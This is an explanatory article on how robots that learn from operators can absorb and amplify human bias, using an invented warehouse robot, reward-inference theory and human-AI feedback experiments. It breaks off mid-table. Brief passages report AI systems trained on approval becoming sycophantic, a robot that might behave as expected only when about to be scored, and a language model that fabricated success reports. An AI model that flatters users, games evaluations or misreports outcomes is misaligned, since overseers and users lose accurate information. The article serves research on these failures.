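# Autonomous systems that reinforce a biased operator: how the feedback loop works and how to test for it

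## The operator, the learning machine and the loop between them

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses some of its own actions with little or no moment-to-moment human control. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones and robotic wheelchairs. Most autonomous systems still have an operator, a person who steers, corrects, supervises or instructs the machine while it runs. Some also learn from their operator, so they adapt to that person's way of working and need less correction.

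A machine that learns from an operator who regularly makes the same mistake can learn to repeat it. The operator then sees the mistake come back as the machine's normal behaviour and has less reason to correct it. In this feedback loop, the machine learns from the operator and in turn changes the operator. Over weeks, the loop can lead a system that passed every test before delivery to behave in ways nobody would have approved. Researchers have studied parts of this loop in robots, decision aids and mathematical models, but they have rarely observed the whole loop in a working robot.

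### A warehouse robot

In an invented example, a robot carries goods through a warehouse where people walk, and the site's safety rule requires it to leave pedestrians 60 cm. An operator watches the robot and can change its path with a joystick at any time, and the robot adjusts its own driving to what the operator does. The operator habitually leaves pedestrians 50 cm, perhaps because the camera makes gaps look wider than they are. On delivery, the robot keeps 60 cm from people when left alone, and it passes its acceptance test, the trial that decides whether the buyer takes the machine. Any fault that appears later must therefore come from use.

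The 60 cm rule is the reference, a standard set outside the loop that applies to both the operator and the robot. Without it, if both left 50 cm, nobody could tell from their behaviour that anything was wrong.

### Bias, random error and preference

Bias means a systematic departure from the reference. This sense of the word comes from the science of measurement, whose standard vocabulary, *VIM definitions with informative annotations* from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), has separate entries for measurement bias and random measurement error. *Systematic error*, a dictionary entry from the instrument maker Beamex, gives the systematic part as the mean of many measurements of the same thing minus the true value.

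The recipe carries over to the warehouse. Each time the operator steers past someone, the gap *x* is the sum of three parts:

*x* = *r* + *b* + *e*

The reference *r* is 60 cm, the bias *b* is −10 cm, and the random error *e* varies from pass to pass and averages zero. One pass may measure 46 cm and the next 53 cm. Over a hundred passes, the random errors largely cancel and the mean settles near 50 cm, but more passes would not remove the 10 cm shortfall. A machine that learns from many examples does much the same averaging, so it loses most of the random error and keeps the bias, which looks like a consistent pattern in the data.

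A preference, like a bias, gives the robot a consistent pattern to learn. An operator who always passes people on the left, or who leaves 70 cm where the aisle is wide, departs from the robot's default without breaking the rule, and a robot that learns this habit is working as intended. The joystick record alone doesn't show whether a habit is legitimate or an error; only comparison with the reference does.

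Much of the literature on robots uses "bias" in a social sense. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, define it as a tendency to weigh disproportionately for or against groups of people, and they warn that robots could replicate and even amplify this bias. The social sense overlaps with the measurement sense when a robot leaves some groups less room than others. The warehouse operator crowds everyone equally, which is a bias only in the measurement sense.

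### Shared control and joint operation

The warehouse robot works under shared control, in which human and machine commands combine or alternate. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) defines the term more narrowly. It requires human and robot to act at the same time on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances, which excludes traded control, where the two take turns. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026), a review of 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024, includes traded control. The wider definition suits a learning machine better because a robot can learn from a complete takeover as well as from a small correction.

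When the operator's and the machine's commands are combined, the designer needs an arbitration rule that sets how much weight each gets. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) describes one on a real legged robot. The arbitration weight was 0.3 and dropped to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick beyond a small dead zone, which gave the operator more authority. The experimenters judged safety by the smallest distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, the same kind of quantity as the warehouse's 60 cm. Nine of ten participants said they would prefer shared control to full manual control for prolonged work.

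If the warehouse robot's controller gave both commands equal weight, then on the first day, before any learning, the robot would pass a pedestrian at 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55 cm. Testing the robot alone would give 60 cm and testing the operator alone would give 50 cm, so neither test would show the actual distance. This is joint operation, in which the result depends on human and machine together, so an assessor cannot judge either by itself. Blending differs from learning because its effect ends when the operator lets go of the joystick, whereas a learned habit stays in the machine.

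### The loop in four steps

1. The operator acts. In the warehouse, the operator steers past a pedestrian at 50 cm.
2. The machine learns. The robot takes the pass as evidence of how to drive near people and shifts its own target distance.
3. The machine acts. On its next trip the robot, driving by itself, leaves somewhat less than 60 cm.
4. The operator adjusts. The operator sees the closer pass and may correct it, but may also let it go, steer less, or come to regard the smaller gap as normal. The next round begins with a slightly different operator.

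Without the second step, the operator is biased but the machine does not change. The machine can still copy the operator's error without the fourth step, but the error no longer reinforces itself. Many research systems may lack the second step. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers and classified only 11 under imitation learning, the category closest to copying an operator, compared with 41 under optimisation and 32 under the blending of inputs.

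Designers have good reasons to include the second step. Abbink and colleagues advise minimising conflict between human and robot by modelling the robot's actions on human behaviour, and add that when conflict does occur, the human must have the time and ability to influence the robot. This is sensible advice for a competent operator. But for the operator who leaves 50 cm, a tug on the joystick from a robot that keeps to 60 cm is one of the few signs that something is wrong, and a robot modelled on that operator would stop giving it.

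Evidence for the fourth step exists for robots, at least over short periods. The user study *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) kept the controller and its method of guessing the user's goal the same and varied only the feedback that users received about the robot's guess. With feedback, the guess switched between goals less often. Since nothing else had changed, the study attributes the difference to how people moved the joystick. The change was an improvement and involved no bias, so the study supports only the general point that people alter their input in response to what a robot shows them.

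*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, 2017) used the same responsiveness on purpose. Its robot estimated how adaptable each user was. It guided adaptable users towards a better strategy, sometimes against their preference, and complied with stubborn ones to keep their trust. In an experiment with human subjects, teams did better with this robot than with one that always followed the participant's preference. A robot that keeps to a good standard can therefore pull a person towards it. But complying with a stubborn operator, which is harmless when the disagreement is about taste, would mean giving up the 60 cm in the warehouse.

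Researchers mostly treat this two-way adjustment as a benefit. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review covering manufacturing, assistive technology, brain-computer interfaces and other fields, calls mutual adaptation crucial for efficient task completion. This may be true as long as at least one side is still tied to the reference.

### Channels of human input

An operator's bias can reach the machine through five channels.

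In learning from demonstration, the operator performs the task and the machine learns from that example. Some methods copy the operator's movements. Others infer a reward function, a score that would explain the operator's actions, and the machine then tries to maximize it. With either method, if the operator leaves a 50 cm gap, the machine learns from an example with a 50 cm gap.

**Correction** means that the operator changes what the machine is already doing. In *LOPAL* (2026), a method for teaching a robot from imperfect demonstrations, a sensor at the robot's wrist measures how hard the person pushes, and the robot yields accordingly. The person's share of control is a number between 0 and 1. It rises quickly during a push and falls more slowly after release, so the person keeps some control after letting go.

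**Rating.** The operator scores behaviour afterwards. Someone used to 50 cm may mark a correct pass as overcautious.

**Instruction.** The operator tells the machine what to do in words or settings, for example to be less timid around people. The use of language in shared control is recent. Hagenow and colleagues found four papers with language-driven control, all from 2023 or later, compared with 54 with joysticks, keyboards and similar devices.

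The operator either **accepts** what the machine is doing by letting it carry on or **overrides** it by taking over. An override is fairly clear evidence of disagreement. Acceptance is much harder to interpret, because an operator who does nothing may approve of a pass at 52 cm, may not have noticed it, or may have been looking at another screen. A machine that counts every minute without an override as approval will greatly overestimate how much the operator approves.

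### Change within a session, across updates and across users

Within a session, a robot may update its estimate of the operator's goal from one second to the next, and the operator may change grip or timing just as fast. Much of this adaptation is lost when the session ends. Changes across updates last, because engineers retrain the model on records from many sessions, perhaps every month, and this alters the robot's behavior when it returns to work. Changes can also spread across users when a manufacturer pools records from several sites. Pooling tends to dilute one operator's quirk but not an error that most operators share, so the next update can introduce that error at a warehouse whose own operator never made it.

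A machine's behaviour can change lastingly without retraining. Even if the maker freezes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, at delivery, the machine's behaviour also depends on the information it reads while running. A stored memory of past sessions, or a user profile with an entry such as "this operator wants closer passes", changes the model's input and therefore the path it produces. An engineer who compared software versions would find no difference between the robot that passed the acceptance test and the one that now crowds people, since the difference shows only in a test with the stored profile loaded.

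Drift is a gradual change in behaviour after deployment without any single faulty step. In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe "silent deviations from intended behavior" that build up unnoticed, and they place the human operator, AI and automatic controller in one loop. For their benchmark, a standard set of test cases, they inserted deviations at known moments into 1,918 records of household tasks. In one record, a rule that locks the fridge takes effect at step 13 and blocks the robot's later attempts to use it. Such precise labels make detectors easy to compare. The warehouse robot's drift has no such clear starting point, because each day's driving looks much like the previous day's.

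Zuniga and colleagues also distinguish their subject from concept drift, the older problem in which the relation between a model's inputs and the correct answers changes. Conventional drift detectors track a model's error rate against a stream of correct answers and raise an alarm when it increases. In the warehouse, the operator supplies those answers, so the robot's measured error would fall as it moved towards 50 cm, and such a detector would show an improvement.

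### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems roadmap

In September 2021, a workshop of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme discussed how to specify what such a system should do and how long the specification holds. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) turned the discussion into a roadmap of ten open challenges, and *Communications of the ACM* published a revised version under the same title in its January 2024 issue. None of the challenges describes a machine that adopts its operator's errors, but three of the roadmap's observations explain why such a feedback loop could escape notice.

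Abeywickrama and colleagues hold that modelling human behaviour is difficult but crucial to the resilience of the whole system. Resilience is, roughly, the ability to maintain a required function under disturbance or recover it afterwards. *Resilient autonomous systems*, the University of York's introduction to the programme's project on the subject, adds the ability to adapt and evolve. If the operator helps keep the warehouse safe, a specification that covers only the robot is incomplete. In *3.1.8 Human/machine interactions*, an entry in its safety assurance guidance, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks developers to identify departures from required behaviour that arise in interactions between people and the system, but the entry's "Practical guidance" section contains only the words "To be determined".

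People also change during long-term assistance. The roadmap's example is a mobility device for a disabled child, who needs different kinds and amounts of help as their perception, movement and emotions develop. A model of the user goes out of date, whether suddenly, gradually or in recurring phases. The child's changes have little to do with the device, but an operator who adjusts to the robot also changes because of it, and that change is harder to separate from ordinary learning on the job.

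Abeywickrama and colleagues write that most processes for setting requirements rest on the assumption that engineers can define a system's functions completely and precisely before it goes into operation. Engineers then move from requirements through design, implementation and testing to deployment. The warehouse robot's acceptance test comes at the end of that sequence, before the robot begins to learn from its operator. For systems whose functions evolve in use, the roadmap calls for new standards and for certification that continues while the system runs.

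## How a machine learns an operator's bias, and why it can enlarge it

A robot cannot directly observe what its operator wants. The warehouse robot has only a record of joystick movements and the gaps that resulted. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such a record to infer a reward function, and with it the operator's goal, instead of copying the movements. A goal carries over to aisles the operator never drove through, where a copied movement may make no sense. But inferring a goal from actions requires an assumption about how people turn goals into actions, and the usual assumption does not allow for mistakes people make consistently.

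### The noisy-rational model

Most methods of this kind assume that people usually pick the best action and sometimes slip, and that costly slips are rarer than cheap ones. As a formula, the probability that a person takes action *a* is

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × *V*(*a*))

Here *V*(*a*) is the value of the action to that person, and ∝ means "is proportional to". β measures how consistently the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Researchers call this the noisy-rational or Boltzmann-rational model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that it is also the standard choice for training language models on human ratings. In that training, β is usually a single fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

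Suppose the warehouse operator's value for a gap *x* falls with the square of its distance from a preferred gap *g*, so that *V*(*x*) = −(*x* − *g*)². The model then predicts a bell curve of gaps centred on *g*, with a variance of 1/(2β). If the robot records a hundred passes that average 50 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, its best fit is *g* = 50 and β ≈ 0.056. The fitted β accounts for the scatter, but *g* includes the operator's 10 cm error, so the robot treats that error as part of the operator's preference. The estimate of *g* also looks very reliable, with a standard error of only 0.3 cm, and more passes would make it look even more reliable.

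The machine attributes the operator's error to the wrong cause because its model of the operator allows for accidentally choosing the wrong action but not for misjudging what an action is worth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person who fitted the model perfectly would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly.

Real operators make errors of judgement that do not average out, even when they see their results immediately. In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020) had people pilot a surveillance drone over ten road junctions. Pilots could fly up to eight rounds at each junction, and later photos tended to add less information than earlier ones. Substantial shares of the pilots flew too many rounds or too few. Pilots also misread random runs of success as a sign that success would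 continue. A robot that used the noisy-rational model to learn from a pilot who flew too many rounds would assign a high value to the extra photos.

### Two explanations of the same record

Two explanations fit the warehouse operator's record equally well. The operator may want a 50 cm gap and see gaps correctly, or may want a 60 cm gap but see every gap as 10 cm wider than it is. In the second case, an actual gap *x* looks like *x* + 10, so the operator values it at −(*x* + 10 − 60)² = −(*x* − 50)², which is also the value function of an operator who wants 50 cm and sees gaps correctly.

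Both accounts therefore give every possible pass the same probability. A learner can only favour the account that made the record more probable, so another thousand passes would not help. The record fixes the difference between the wish and the misjudgement, and nothing else. The accounts come apart only when something changes what the operator sees:

| Gap the operator wants | How much wider gaps look | Average gap on record | Average gap with an accurate distance display |
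|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| 60 cm | 10 cm | 50 cm | 60 cm |
| 70 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm | 70 cm |

The display works only if the operator reads it and trusts it. It is easier for a supervisor to ask the operator how much room they mean to leave. An answer of "60 cm" probably indicates a misjudgement, although the operator may just be reciting the rule.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) builds questions into the learning method. The robot first collects demonstrations without guidance, then directs the person's attention to features of the task that those demonstrations left unclear and collects more. The method assumes the same goal behind both batches but gives each its own set of β values, one for every feature, so a guided demonstration can count as better evidence about distance than an unguided one. The researchers tuned those values on simulated human feedback.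 The method targets inattention rather than a distorted view. An operator who paid close attention to the gap on a misleading camera image would still leave 50 cm.

### The impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of the problem. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns wants into behaviour, including skill, habit and error. Even an observer who knows the person's behaviour perfectly cannot use it to rule out any reward function, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the person wants.

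Scientists often escape such results by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes planner and reward together, and found that this measure favours the wrong explanations. One of the shortest is that the person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless. Another is that the person wants exactly what they do at each moment and does it perfectly, which is close to what the noisy-rational robot infers about its operator. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite wishes and is just as systematically bad at fulfilling them.

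The results about length hold only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable programming languages, and they argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. They reason that a realistic account of a person must include the size of each bias in each situation, which takes a great deal of detail. People also disagree across cultures about what is rational, and sometimes contradict their own earlier answers.

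People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions about what others want and how they fail. They argue that observation alone could not have supplied these "normative assumptions", and that a machine needs such assumptions too.

In the warehouse, the 60 cm rule can serve as a standard for what counts as a mistake. It doesn't show what the operator wants, but that hardly matters for pedestrian safety. Where no rule exists, for example on how long to wait at a blind corner, the designer has to decide what would count as a mistake before the robot can look for one.

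### A user who learns from distorted experience

The warehouse operator's misjudgement is constant, but people also learn from results, and the way they learn might reveal a bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, examined this possibility in a mathematical model. Their user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, like a row of slot machines, a setup known as a multi-armed bandit. After each try, the user updates their beliefs about that option. To choose the next one, the user draws a plausible success rate for each option from those beliefs and picks the option with the highest, a rule known as Thompson sampling. A biased user reasons just as correctly, but from distorted outcomes. The observer sees only the choices.

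In the simpler of the model's two biases, the distortion is static. The user registers a real success as a success with probability *u*, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability *v*. An option with a true success rate μ then feels like one with the rate

ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ)

With *u* = 0.75 and *v* = 0.15, an option that succeeds 60% of the time feels to the biased user like 51%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time feels like 27%. An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs, but for whom the true rates are 51% and 27%, makes any given sequence of choices with the same probability as the biased user. Both make their first choice with the same probabilities, and whichever option they choose, they register a success with the same probability. After the same experiences they hold the same beliefs, so the same reasoning applies to every later choice. An observer who knows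 only that the user is one of these two, and starts at even odds, will stay at even odds however many choices they see.

The simulations agreed with the proof. Statistical classifiers given up to 800 choices per user identified the biased user with an accuracy of 0.500 ± 0.003, no better than guessing. An observer who also saw the true outcomes could tell the users apart. The theorem does not strictly cover the warehouse, where the operator misreads distances rather than successes, but the problem has the same structure. A bias in the person produces the same record as a difference in something the observer cannot see, either the person's goal or the world they act in.

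Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which the user discounts a failure more heavily the surer they are that the option is good. If the user's starting beliefs about the other options meet a certain condition, the user has a positive probability of picking an inferior option forever. In a simulation with four options, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as the unbiased one by round 1,000. Whether an observer could detect this bias from the user's choices alone is an open question.

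The observer can detect the bias by making the user's favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulation, about 16 forced failures were enough to classify users with 95% accuracy, far fewer than the 260 given by the worst-case formula. A gentler version, which interferes only when the user picks the option unprompted, took 27 rounds but exposed an unbiased user to 9.6 failures on average instead of 16.1.

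The test depends on the user already being confident in the option and on the bias growing with confidence. It can fail completely if the bias is static. If the user never mistakes a failure for a success (*v* = 0), a forced failure looks the same to biased and unbiased users, so the observer learns nothing from it. An operator with a steady misjudgement, like the one in the warehouse, may therefore be harder to identify than a stubborn one.

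No people took part in these experiments. In one, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, played the user. It sometimes reported a success after a failed outcome, in up to 35% of cases when its prompt contained a strong record of earlier successes. Biechy and colleagues consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and they want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. In a warehouse, staged near misses would be dangerous as well. An accurate distance display also changes what the operator perceives, but by adding true information.

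### How wrong the inferred goal can be

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so the size of the resulting mistake matters too. In shared control, for example, an operator who is new to the joystick may steer so badly that the robot infers the wrong destination. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of the person leads to only a small error in the inferred goal.

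In the worst case it does not. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they constructed a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes, yet whose inferred goal is badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because it distorts the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Hong and colleagues therefore added a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that making a goal more important to someone never revives an action that the same change had already made less attractive. With this condition, the expected squared error in the goal is at most

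(2/*c*) × *D*

where *D* measures how far the person's actual behaviour lies from the model's prediction, and *c* measures how sharply the behaviour depends on the goal.

The warehouse operator who wants 60 cm but misjudges by 10 cm shows what the bound permits. The model predicts a bell curve centred on 60 cm, but the actual curve is centred on 50 cm, and both have a standard deviation of 3 cm. For these curves *D* = 10²/(2 × 3²) ≈ 5.6 and *c* = 1/3², so the bound is 100 cm², or an error of 10 cm, which is the error the robot makes. The guarantee prevents a small misjudgement from producing an absurd goal, but it allows the robot to take on all of the operator's bias.

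Hong and colleagues tested the relation with simulated biases and with people. In a grid of squares with lava traps, a simulated person underestimated how often moves go astray and headed for a distant goal when a safer reward lay nearby. Ten people then supplied demonstrations in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A learning algorithm built on the assumption that they were near-perfect pilots inferred the wrong location for the pad. The error shrank gradually as the experimenters mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into the assumed model.

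This is encouraging for anyone who can improve the model, but the experimenters knew where the landing pad was, so they could tell the players' errors from their aims. Someone who has only the operator's record can't distinguish them, for the reasons given by Armstrong and Mindermann and by Biechy and colleagues. Errors that fade with practice are less troublesome, because a person's later actions show what they were trying to do earlier. But the warehouse operator gets no sign that anything is wrong, so has no reason to improve.

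### When a machine only copies

A machine copies an operator's bias without enlarging it when it reproduces the operator's average, gives each example the same weight, and works in situations like those in the record. The warehouse robot learns 50 cm from an operator who averages 50 cm, so it has the same 10 cm bias as the operator.

Even a robot that copies the operator's average exactly can break the rule more often than the operator does, because its gaps don't vary. If the rule requires at least 60 cm, an operator who averages 58 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm breaks it on about 69% of passes. A robot that always leaves 58 cm breaks it every time, though only by 2 cm. An assessor who measures only the average gap will miss the increase in violations, because the average hasn't changed.

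In the stricter sense, a machine enlarges an operator's bias when its average departure from the reference exceeds the operator's. This can happen in a single round of learning, before any operator has reacted to the robot. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot observed it in an image classifier that learned from people's slightly biased judgements of faces and became more biased than they were. For robots, the case for enlargement still rests mainly on how the learning methods work.

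### Choosing the likeliest option

Suppose a pallet blocks the middle of an aisle and the camera does not show which side is wider. Each side is wider half the time, so an unbiased driver would favor neither, but the operator goes left in 60% of these cases.

If an operator goes left in 60% of unclear cases, a learning method that always predicts left will match the operator's choice 60% of the time. A method that predicts left at random in 60% of cases will match it only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Always predicting left is more accurate, so a robot that acts on its best prediction goes left in 100% of unclear cases, which increases the bias from 10 percentage points above an even split to 50.

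Inverse reinforcement learning can produce the same result. Under the noisy-rational model, a 60:40 split in favour of left means that β times the difference in value between left and right is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which is a slight preference. But the robot then chooses the action with the highest reward, however small the advantage, so it always goes left. The method includes noise in its model of the person but not in the robot's own choices. If the robot chose with the same noise, it would go left 60% of the time and reproduce the person's bias without enlarging it. Designers have reasons to avoid this, since pedestrians cannot easily anticipate a robot that picks its side at random.

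Picking the most likely option enlarges a bias mainly when the machine must choose between separate alternatives, such as left or right, stop or go, or which person goes first. It does not enlarge a gap that follows a bell curve around 50 cm, because the most likely gap is also the average gap.

### Relying on an easy cue

A machine can also apply an operator's error in situations where the operator would not have made it. Suppose the operator crowds only people who are standing still, and nearly all of them are order pickers in orange vests. The vest may be easier to detect on camera than the lack of movement. If the robot learns to leave 50 cm whenever it detects an orange vest, it will also crowd pickers who are walking. Of 100 pickers, 60 of them standing still, the operator would crowd 60 and the robot would crowd all 100, though it would come no closer to each person than the operator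 does.

Londoño and colleagues describe this as model-level bias, as distinct from bias in the data. Their example is a robot that learns to navigate from recordings of human paths. The model may encode people's gender even if nobody entered gender as an input and no human could tell it from the paths. Deleting a sensitive attribute from the data therefore gives little protection when other features carry the same information. An engineer who checks the demonstrations may also find nothing wrong, because the faulty association arises in training.

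### Overweighting the evidence that fits

Some robots keep a lasting model of each user's preferences, abilities and habits. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, reserve the word "personalisation" for these systems. They use "adaptation" for behaviour that needs no such model, such as a robot lowering its voice in a noisy room.

A robot's profile of a person can become biased and then hard to correct. At first the robot has little data about the person, so it may rely on assumptions about people of that age, gender or culture, or infer too much from a few ambiguous signals, such as a hesitation. Its learning method may then give extra weight to behaviour that fits the profile and discount behaviour that does not, because a stable profile makes for good predictions. The robot may also stop trying alternatives, and then it collects no evidence against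 the profile.

This can push a profile beyond the person's own bias. Suppose half the warehouse operator's passes leave 45 cm and half leave 55 cm, for an average of 50 cm. The profile already contains the entry "prefers close passes", and the learning method counts each close pass twice. The weighted average is (2 × 45 + 55)/3 ≈ 48 cm, so the robot leaves about 12 cm less than the rule requires, compared with 10 cm less on average for the operator.

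Like a drift detector that takes its correct answers from the operator, the system is unlikely to reveal the problem through its own measurements. Andriella and colleagues point out that it predicts the user accurately and grows more confident. They recommend outside audits of the profile's fairness, its accuracy and the range of behaviour it still allows for. They also warn against reusing an old profile for a new user or as a default setting.

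The consequences depend on how long the interaction lasts and what it is for. A robot that greets visitors for a few minutes may misjudge them, but the effect is usually minor. A tutoring or rehabilitation robot that underestimates someone for months may withhold difficult exercises and so slow their progress. Andriella and colleagues base this analysis on existing research and workshop debates among experts, and they report no experiment of their own. It is still unknown how often working robots form such profiles and how inaccurate the profiles are.

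### Training for approval

When people teach a machine by rating its actions instead of demonstrating them, they do not give ratings in the way that a simple learning method is designed for. In the 2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen by sending it rewards. The trainers used rewards both to grade what the robot had just done and to encourage what it should do next, and they praised more than they criticised. The robot learned better when trainers had a separate way to guide it.

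Many later systems ask people to compare two behaviours and pick the better one. Someone who is generous with praise still has to choose, so a general leaning towards praise does less damage. The usual formula is a version of the noisy-rational model, in which the probability of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r*A − *r*B)))

with *r*A and *r*B as the rewards of the two behaviours. A steady misjudgement passes straight through this formula. An operator who finds 60 cm overcautious and prefers the 50 cm pass in three comparisons out of four gives the closer pass a higher reward.

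The machine may then go further than the operator asked. If the operator compares only passes at 50 cm and 60 cm, the data contain no information about 40 cm. A simple reward model in which each centimetre closer adds the same amount fits these comparisons. The reward keeps rising as the robot gets closer, so a robot that maximises it will pass as close as its other limits allow. The operator might have rejected a 40 cm pass but never had the chance to rate one.

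*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying β so that less trustworthy judgements count for less, but this would not help if every judgement has the same bias.

Training a system on human approval can also reward it for agreeing with the user. Reviewing earlier work on language models, Biechy and colleagues describe how systems that maximise immediate human approval come to mirror the user's initial assumptions and don't show the user evidence against them. Researchers call this sycophancy. The evidence comes from chatbots, which can agree in words. A robot would have to agree through its behaviour, for example by driving the way its operator expects whenever the operator is about to score it.

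### Learning from many teachers

Pooling records from many operators helps less when the operators share more of their bias. Suppose each operator's bias is the sum of a shared part and a personal part, and the personal parts vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 6 cm. Averaging over *N* operators leaves all of the shared part, plus a remainder of typically 6/√*N* cm, which is about 1 cm for 36 operators. But if they all use the same camera, and it makes every gap look 8 cm wider than it is, the robot will still learn to leave gaps 8 cm too narrow.

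Averaging works best when people err in different directions. The drone pilots whom Protte and colleagues studied included both overconfident and underconfident ones, and their errors would partly cancel in a pooled record. Pooling also gives the most influence to whoever supplies the most data. Londoño and colleagues explain that a model trained for the best overall performance fits the well-represented groups and does worse for the rest. If the night shift contributes few records, for example, the robot might suit only the day shift.

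A robot that always picks the most likely option can lose much of the benefit of averaging across operators. Suppose that 20 of 36 operators go left in 60% of unclear cases and the other 16 go right in 60%. The pooled record shows 51% left, so averaging has almost removed the bias. But left is still slightly more likely, so the robot goes left in every unclear case.

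## How working with the machine changes the operator

Once the warehouse robot has learned its operator's error, the operator sees that error repeatedly. Passes that used to leave 60 cm now leave about 50 cm. The operator's response then determines whether the error reinforces itself.

Four processes can pull an operator's judgement towards what the machine does. The operator may accept a single output without checking it, such as one close pass, by assuming the robot has measured the gap. After hundreds of close passes, 50 cm may start to look normal, so that the operator steers that close unprompted. When the robot's passes match the operator's own, the operator may take this as a sign that both are right. An operator who rarely touches the joystick may also get worse at judging gaps. Accepting an output affects only that pass, but the other three processes can change how the operator works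 alone.

The evidence comes from people using decision aids, image generators, chatbots and medical software, not from people steering a robot that had learned from them.

### Accepting a single output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, studied it in a virtual-reality drone flight. Seventeen people watched the ground from the drone and decided whether each object was a target. A marker over the object turned red if an AI had classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants knew that the AI made mistakes and that the final judgement was theirs, but had only 2.5 seconds to press a button.

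In the harder version, set in poor light, participants gave the right answer in about 84% of all trials but in only 43.5% of those where the colour was wrong. Even when they felt very sure of their answer, they were right in only about 58% of the trials where the colour was wrong.

The researchers then combined the recorded answers into simulated teams of eight that decided by majority vote. The teams were right 99% of the time when the colour was right and 42.6% of the time when it was wrong, which was no better than one person did with a wrong colour. Pooling the answers could not help because the wrong colour pushed everyone towards the same wrong answer, as a misleading camera does to warehouse operators who share it.

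Every trial included a colour, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done in the same poor light without one. But guessing between two answers should succeed about half the time, so a score below 50% suggests that the colour misled them. Recordings of brain activity support this explanation. Participants who followed a wrong colour still showed different brain responses to targets and non-targets, which Baker and colleagues take as a sign that they had seen the difference and made the mistake later, when deciding. The study had 17 participants, so their interpretation is tentative.

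### Learning from repeated exposure

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments, with 1,401 participants in total, that followed a bias from people into a machine and back into people.

In the main experiment, 50 people each viewed 100 arrays of faces and judged whether the faces in each were on average more sad or more happy. Each array showed 12 faces for half a second. The faces were computer blends of a sad and a happy expression, so the researchers knew the right answers. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points.

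The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified about 65% of them as "more sad", a bias of 15 points, five times that of the people whose answers it was trained on. The same classifier trained on the correct answers got 96% of the arrays right and showed almost no bias, so the bias came from training on the human answers.

Two further training runs suggested that noise was the cause. When the researchers switched 3% of the correct answers to "more sad", the classifier's bias was also 3 points. When they used random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", the classifier answered "more sad" every time. A warehouse robot that always picks the more likely side of an aisle amplifies a slight bias in the same way.

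A new group of 50 people then worked with the classifier. They first judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time, so they started with no overall bias. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs 33% of the time.

Participants' initial answers also changed, even though they gave these before seeing the classifier's judgment of the array. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. Participants could not have been copying the classifier's answers, so they must have picked up its bias. They had little to gain from this, because the classifier judged only 66% of the arrays correctly, compared with 63% for the people who had trained it.

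The people who trained the classifier never worked with it, and the researchers did not retrain it on the second group's answers. The experiment therefore shows that a bias can pass from people to a machine and then to other people, but not what happens when a machine feeds an operator's own error back to them.

### Human partners and false labels

To test whether a human partner would have the same effect, Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with people. Fifty participants saw the first group's answers and then judged new arrays themselves. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the first group's 53%. Another 50 people then worked with these participants' answers and showed no significant change in bias.

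Of two more groups of 50, one worked with the classifier but believed its answers came from a person, and the other worked with human answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
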